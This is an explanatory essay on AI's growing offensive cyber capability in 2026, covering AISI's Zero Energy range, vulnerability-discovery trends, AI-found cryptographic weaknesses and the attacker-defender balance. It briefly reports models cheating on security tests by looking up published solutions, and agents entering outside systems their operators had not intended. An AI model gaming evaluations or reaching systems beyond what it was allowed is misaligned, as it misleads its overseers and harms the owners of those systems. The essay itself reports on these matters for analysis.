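AI has become good at computer security without an intelligence explosion. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated company network AISI had built, in every run they completed and with no human help. Results like this could mean that AI is faster than human experts, that it is cheaper, or that it can do things no expert can. There is good evidence for the first two in some kinds of security work, but hardly any for the third.

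### A network with no planted way in

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI has to plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when one of them fails. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed the design's security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security.

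The models received a goal but no hints about how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Still, the improvement since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is too large to be luck. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with more time or different instructions.

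Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's staff had spent five months building and securing the network, Zero Energy. Some news coverage compared the two times, but the five months don't indicate how long human attackers would need to break in.

AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. It was most struck by the way the models succeeded, which it called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its earlier ranges.

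Zero Energy was easier than a real company's network in some ways. It had automatic protections but no security team to watch for intruders and try to stop them. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test getting in separately from moving around inside the network. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to explore.

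AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have helped the models do more.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its rules for dangerous abilities. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results evidence of the second ability, but results from a single simulated network cannot establish the first.

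### Unknown flaws in real products

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular had planted no flaws and had no ready-made solutions. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
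| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's expectations did not reliably predict which challenges would be difficult for AI. Even so, neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unreported flaws, including in a widely used database and an up-to-date phone. It also found one in a common web browser, although Irregular had switched off a protection that normally limits the damage. The model failed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

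In a separate set of short tasks, Irregular tested how well models evade defences. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so Astra was barely better at evasion despite being much better at finding and using flaws. An intruder in a live network needs to evade defences, but Zero Energy had no defenders to alert.

Scores on older security tests may be too high because models sometimes cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Without a warning against cheating, 37% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those successes lowered the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. Warnings reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Models could not have looked up a solution to Zero Energy, because AISI had just built it and had switched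 off internet access.

### How long a task AI can complete

AISI and the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research have both measured AI's time horizons in security, judging each task's length by how long a professional would need.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The task lengths come from timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks at the 80% standard.

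In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not measure how much better, because its longest task would take an expert only twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

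Lyptus measured AI's offensive cyber capabilities using ten professionals and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon at a 50% success rate, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time, had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Two leading models of early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had reached time horizons of about three hours.

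Those figures depend heavily on how much computation a model may use. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker or defender who can use more tokens may therefore already have abilities that a test with a low token limit would not show until about a year later.

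The two studies used different tasks, limits and success rates, so their time horizons are not directly comparable, but they found similar rates of growth. AISI also calculated from METR's data that time horizons for software work in general had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Security skill has grown at about the same pace as programming skill, which fits the idea that improving one also improves the other.

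AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can link many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network where the attacker already has access. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

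If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the chance of getting through each one from 96.3% to 98.4% would double a model's success rate from 30% to 60%. This may partly explain why models can fail a long test completely and then, a few months later, pass it almost every time.

### More flaws found in 2026

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the vulnerabilities that 21 of these organisations recorded in the two most serious categories. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

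The organisations may have found more flaws because Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, or because they searched harder, helped by Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI could not separate the two causes. It also noted a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that even some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

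A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports the sceptics. Its developers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI found stronger evidence of an advance in writing exploits. It combined the results of about fifteen security tests into one index, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skill at writing exploits also helps developers repair software, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so they waste less time on false alarms.

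In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked at vulnerability counts across a wider range of software. The table compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 by late June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by early August | 11 times | At least 46% |
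| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Going by the curl figures, Mythos Preview found so little there because other AI tools had already made searching for flaws much more productive, leaving few easy ones to find.

The counts for Firefox and Microsoft are harder to interpret, because most of the extra flaws are not credited to AI. Companies may not record which tools they used, or fear of AI may have led them to search harder by ordinary means. The counts also overstate the importance of the change, since serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. Of the 15 flaws in curl credited to AI, 12 were in the lowest severity category, compared with 10 of the other 21. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

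### Attacks in the autumn

Attackers did not use all these discoveries right away. According to VulnCheck, a security company whose figures METR quotes, the number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. But attackers often start using a flaw months or years after someone reports it, so the second figure may catch up.

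In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in one month developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks. Horne said the danger came from old flaws that people could now find and exploit on a huge scale, not from new forms of attack.

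Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers work on a larger scale. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers used were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Organisations that had neglected basic precautions had less time before attackers exploited this.

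A week later, AISI described models doing original security research. The two accounts are compatible because most attackers either don't use those models or use them only with safeguards in place. The NCSC said that many attackers relied on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Lyptus estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind the leading closed ones in security. AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, but warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps as quickly. If open models stay about half a year behind, attackers could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. The NCSC responded to AISI's results on the day they appeared. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress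 in AI had changed the risks for every organisation.

During several tests in 2026, AI agents also entered outside systems, which their operators had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the controls AISI added before resuming most of its own tests.

### Faster, cheaper or beyond any expert

The evidence is clearest on cost. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in computing. METR paid programmers $150 an hour to take part in a trial. At that rate, a human attacker would have to succeed within about 67 minutes to cost less, which is hardly plausible for a network that experts had tried to secure. The comparison leaves out the cost of developing the model, but an attacker or defender who uses it pays only a small part of that.

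AI is cheaper only for work it can do, and so far it can't do Irregular's elite challenges. People may also have to check the flaws an AI reports, and their time can cost more than the computing.

AI is also faster than experts when there is a lot of work to divide up. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that took part in Project Glasswing, said leading models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. That is at least 17 times as fast, although the company was describing its own work, not a controlled comparison. Much of the gain probably comes from running many copies at once.

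It is less clear that a single AI is faster than a single expert. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost two days to get through Zero Energy, and a good human team might have taken less time. To find out, AISI would have to give professionals the same network, goal and starting access, and time them.

AI also lets non-experts do expert work. Anthropic said that staff with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning. This could change security even if AI never surpasses the best human experts, because far more people could do what only a few specialists can do now.

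There is much less evidence that AI can do what no expert can. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but said that it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. AI has found some flaws that had survived for years in heavily tested software, but experts may have missed them only because nobody has time to examine every line of every program. The original research on Zero Energy was new for an AI, but human experts do such research too. In cryptography, AI has found mathematical results that had escaped specialists. In other areas of security, the best evidence would be an AI's success against a target that leading experts had long attacked without success. Irregular's elite challenges and fully hardened targets come closest to that, and GPT-6 Astra failed on them.

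### Which came first

The early progress in security came mainly from human researchers and growing amounts of compute, with little contribution from AI improving itself. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months covers a period that began in late 2024, but in February 2025 studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up only after October 2025.

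The more recent gains may owe more to the feedback loop, because Mythos Preview and both Astra models appeared after AI had begun to help substantially with research. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it does not show how much AI helped OpenAI build the Astra models. But even if AI also doubled OpenAI's pace of progress, the same security abilities would probably have arrived without AI's help, though a year of progress would have taken two.

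METR's count of discoveries also suggests that AI can affect security without an intelligence explosion. The number of known vulnerabilities rose sharply, but METR found no clear acceleration in seven public measures of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained an average of about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI contributed five improvements to a competition to train NanoGPT quickly, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. AI also set a speed record for training an image-recognition program, cutting the time by about 23%, but this was not unusually large compared with earlier records.

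The measure for security rose before the one for research on algorithms, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI had to transform that research first. METR offers several explanations. People may have spent far more money on looking for vulnerabilities, or AI may be better suited to that work. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which is more likely given METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

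The two kinds of discovery also differ in what counts as a success. Any new flaw, however minor, adds to the number of known vulnerabilities, but a new algorithm sets a record only if it beats the best published one. An AI with average skill could therefore find hundreds of flaws by searching long enough, yet set no records. So METR's comparison is weak evidence that the feedback loop in AI research is slow, but good evidence that AI can change computer security before that loop takes off.

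## What stronger AI could not break, and whether defenders gain as much

A more intelligent attacker can find flaws that others have missed, but only if those flaws exist, so how far AI could surpass human experts in security depends partly on the systems it attacks. Researchers have proved that a few programs do what their designers specified. One encryption method provably keeps messages secret from any attacker, however intelligent. Most of the encryption that protects the internet has no such proof, and AI has already found weaknesses in some of it.

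### Secrecy that no intelligence can break

To use a one-time pad, the sender and receiver must already share a secret key that is random, as long as the message, and never used again. Suppose the message is the single digit 3 and the key is the random digit 4. The sender adds them and transmits 7, dropping the tens digit if the sum is above 9. The receiver subtracts 4 and gets 3.

An eavesdropper who sees the 7 learns nothing about the message. It could be 0 with a key of 7, 1 with a key of 6, and so on up to 9 with a key of 8. Every key is equally likely, so the 7 fits every possible message equally well. If the eavesdropper thought there was a 60% chance that the message was 3 before seeing the 7, the chance is still 60% afterwards. A superintelligence could do no better, because the transmission contains no information about the message. Longer messages work the same way, with a new key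 digit for each message digit.

This guarantee covers very little. If the sender uses the key 4 again for the message 8, the eavesdropper sees 7 and then 2, and can tell that the second message is 5 more than the first (again dropping tens). Someone who changes the 7 to an 8 in transit turns the message into a 4, and the receiver won't notice. People who have never met have no shared key, so the one-time pad is useless for most shopping or banking online. An attacker would do better to steal the key, or to break into a computer that displays the message.

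### Programs with a proof

In formal verification, researchers write a specification, an exact description of what a program should do, and then a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program does it. Their best-known success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls what every other program may use. A team in Australia completed the main proof in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

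The proof rules out many of the programming mistakes that attackers usually exploit. It also makes seL4 good at keeping programs apart, so that a flaw in one need not endanger the others. In a project for the American defence research agency DARPA, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's software but could not get into the flight controls.

The proof still depends on the processor working correctly, and on the code that starts the system and some low-level instructions being right. The original proof also depended on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, but later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proof doesn't cover flaws in the programs that run on seL4, and it doesn't cover every way in which the timing of a computer's operations can reveal secrets. In 2018, researchers announced that many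 modern processors could leak secrets between programs, even if the programs had no mistakes. An AI that found no error in seL4's code could look for a false assumption of this kind.

The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the library's programmer had specified that when a reader types a number of weeks, the website should extend the book's due date by that many weeks. A program that renews a book for 5,000 weeks would meet this specification, and a proof would confirm it.

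Most software remains unverified because verification takes so much labor. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, the Linux kernel, with more than 30 million lines, would take around 70,000 person-years. If 200,000 copies of an AI could each match an expert's speed and quality, they could finish in about four months. This estimate is very optimistic, because Linux was not designed for verification and nobody has written a complete specification of it. But an intelligence explosion could make proof practical for far more software than it is today.

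### Problems that people assume are hard

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. It depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and seem very hard in the other. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a moment, but finding the two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes longer. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the same problem with numbers hundreds of digits long. People trust it because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one, but nobody has proved that none exists. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that AI might break such assumptions by doing better mathematics.

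AI had already found attacks in July that the experts had missed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The attack on a small version of HAWK takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, but *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that its designers withdrew it.

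The model did much less damage to AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. It improved an attack on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, but even the improved attack is impractical. If AI broke all public-key cryptography, people could still use AES, but they would need another way to exchange keys.

Even a strong cryptographic method can fail if people use it carelessly. In November, a cryptocurrency executive who had heard about an unpublished Anthropic paper posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its title so he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how someone recovered the title by using AI to guess plausible ones until the fingerprint matched. The AI did not break the fingerprint method, which protects only what an attacker can't guess.

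### The lattice results of November 2026

The paper was about lattices, regular grids of points that can extend into hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers use them because some problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given location, seem to become extremely hard as the number of dimensions grows. They hope these problems will remain hard even for quantum computers, which exploit quantum physics and could break RSA if engineers built large enough ones. Cryptography designed to resist quantum computers is called post-quantum.

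The American standards agency NIST chose lattices for two of its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes a reassurance in the security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, that the best known attacks did not use the structure.

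On November 30, Anthropic published four papers produced with unreleased Claude models. One presents a quantum algorithm that uses the structure of structured lattices and, in theory, solves some problems on them much faster than anyone had expected. The other three support the security of unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the American government two weeks before publication.

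The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time: its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than exponentially. The table compares simple examples of polynomial, quasi-polynomial and exponential growth for a problem of size *n*.

| *n* | Polynomial, *n*³ | Quasi-polynomial, *n* to the power log₂ *n* | Exponential, 2 to the power *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
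| 16 | 2^12 steps | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured pieces of size 256. At that size, the attack needs far more than the 2^64 steps in the simple example. If 2^64 steps were enough, large quantum computers would seriously threaten both standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far less computation, but still too much to be practical.

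The difference comes largely from the number of pieces. The standards increase security by adding pieces of the same size, whereas the new attack has its advantage when the pieces get bigger. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update from Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, who points out that the computation required grows exponentially as pieces are added. He thinks the danger to real systems may depend heavily on whether someone can reduce that growth.

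CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect a better attack soon, but doesn't know whether it will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but Reuters, which Tsai also quotes, reported that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

All three still favour moving to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack. CIRG also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all. NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices,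 as a backup for ML-KEM.

The supporting papers are good news, but an AI's failure to find an attack is harder to interpret than its success. A failure means more if the AI searched hard with several approaches than if it stopped after an hour. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break, and how much effort they spent on each.

AI has also weakened an assumption behind the security of lattice cryptography against ordinary computers. CIRG mentions that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponentially long to solve. Researchers have used that result to attack structured lattices slightly faster without a quantum computer. Neither discovery breaks a current standard, but both show that decades of expert agreement guarantee less security against AI than they did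 against people.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

A few days later, governments and AI companies confirmed that AI had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

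The companies did not say which systems are affected. Three American agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, said in a statement on December 2 that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the next day that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies later confirmed that the weaknesses are real, but not that anyone can yet use them in practice.

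In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) tried to work out what had happened from the National Security Agency's (NSA) advice to organisations. The agency told them to look for several older methods, including the most common size of elliptic curve, a kind of mathematics that secures much of the web. It accepted RSA and larger curves as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that the common curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack needed no quantum computer. This inference is plausible, but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it.

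Secrecy gives attackers fewer clues but makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the lack of information is causing panic, and that a rushed replacement will cost more and could take important systems down. He cites a Reuters report from December 6 that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. The NSA protects American government systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it might have reasons to keep a weakness secret.

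The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes calls to stop such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have restricted access to their findings and added safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop similar attacks. If a rival's AI is only months behind, stopping the research would mostly deprive defenders of their head start.

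### Whether the same AI helps defenders more

Attackers and defenders can use equally good AI and still benefit unequally. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side's AI has the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender searches first and repairs whatever it finds. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can then use on average, if the two searches are independent.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws where owners install every repair | Usable flaws where owners install none |
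|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

When owners install patches, better AI helps attackers at first, because defenders still miss many of the flaws that attackers find. Later it helps defenders, because hardly any flaws are left to find. When owners don't install patches, every improvement in AI helps attackers. An intelligence explosion could therefore make well-maintained systems safer than ever and leave neglected ones almost defenceless.

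Defenders' main advantage is that they can look for flaws before attackers do. A company can search its own code before releasing it, often including source code that outsiders can't see. One repair can protect every customer who installs it. AI companies can also give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and can search for weaknesses themselves with models that nobody outside the company has used. If attackers later get a similar model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which defenders may already have fixed. This makes the defenders' position better than the table suggests.

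Curl offers some support for this, because earlier AI tools had left little there for Mythos Preview to find. But a much more capable AI might still find flaws in curl that all of these systems missed.

AI also helps repair flaws. It can write a patch, test whether the exploit still works, and check that the rest of the program behaves as before. For the most important code, it could also prove that the patched program meets its specification. Epoch AI reports that two companies used Mythos Preview to discover which minor flaws could be combined into a serious exploit, so they knew which ones to repair first. Attackers can do the same with minor flaws that other companies decided to ignore.

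Attackers may gain more than defenders because finding a flaw takes less work than removing it everywhere. An attacker needs one working exploit and one system that is still vulnerable. The defender has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and then thousands of organisations have to test and install it. Some can't do so until a factory stops for maintenance or a hospital can spare a machine. Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes.

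Soghoian cites the recent network fault at the American aviation authority, which grounded flights across the country, as an example of the damage that network changes can do. Organisations that wait before installing a patch may therefore be weighing the risk of an attack against the risk of an outage, rather than being careless. Better AI for attackers makes waiting more dangerous but does not make hasty changes any safer.

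Cryptography is harder to repair than an ordinary program because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Valsorda explains that signatures are fully secure only after an organisation stops trusting every old key whose signatures an attacker could forge. Switching to a new method also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have the means, so a secret that must be kept for twenty years may be exposed even if its owner switches tomorrow.

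Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. Both are rich technology companies that know what the weaknesses are, and they still expect to need up to seven months. A small hospital or a water company will probably need longer.

### How much time an explosion would leave

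AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The table shows how much that length would grow while an organisation installed a patch, if the trend continued or if an intelligence explosion sped it up.

| Time needed for the repair | At the same pace | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
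| 3 months | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | About 80 times |
| 7 months | 2.8 times | 22 times | About 30,000 times |

The largest figures are speculative, since nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far. But a three-month repair that is reasonable when attackers' AI improves by half in that time would be far too slow if their AI improved eightyfold, because attackers could find a whole new set of flaws before the organisation finished.

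AI would speed up defence too, but slow steps would limit the gain, as they do in AI research. If finding a flaw and writing the patch take 10 days of a 60-day repair, an AI that does both instantly still leaves 50 days of testing, approval and installation. Much of the testing could get faster too, but somebody still has to decide when to shut down a factory or replace a machine that can't run the new software.

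The effect also depends on who speeds up. Models that anyone can download have recently been about half a year behind the leading ones in security. If an explosion made everyone progress ten times as fast, attackers would catch up with today's leading model in about 18 days instead of six months, and defenders would have only that long to make their repairs. If the explosion happened inside one company and its rivals kept their old pace, that company's AI could find flaws long before anyone else's. Defenders could then have more time than they do now, provided the company told them what it found and kept its model from being stolen.

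If a company used its lead to attack, or lost control of its AI, defenders would face an AI far ahead of anything they could use. They might not know what to repair until after an attack. Early access programmes would not help, because they depend on the leader wanting to share.

Epoch AI concluded in June that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, developers and users would have to patch vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. They can do some of the slow work in advance, without knowing which flaw an AI will find next. An organisation can list the software and cryptography it uses, replace devices that no longer receive patches, and practise installing urgent repairs. CIRG recommends building systems in which one cryptographic method can quickly replace another.
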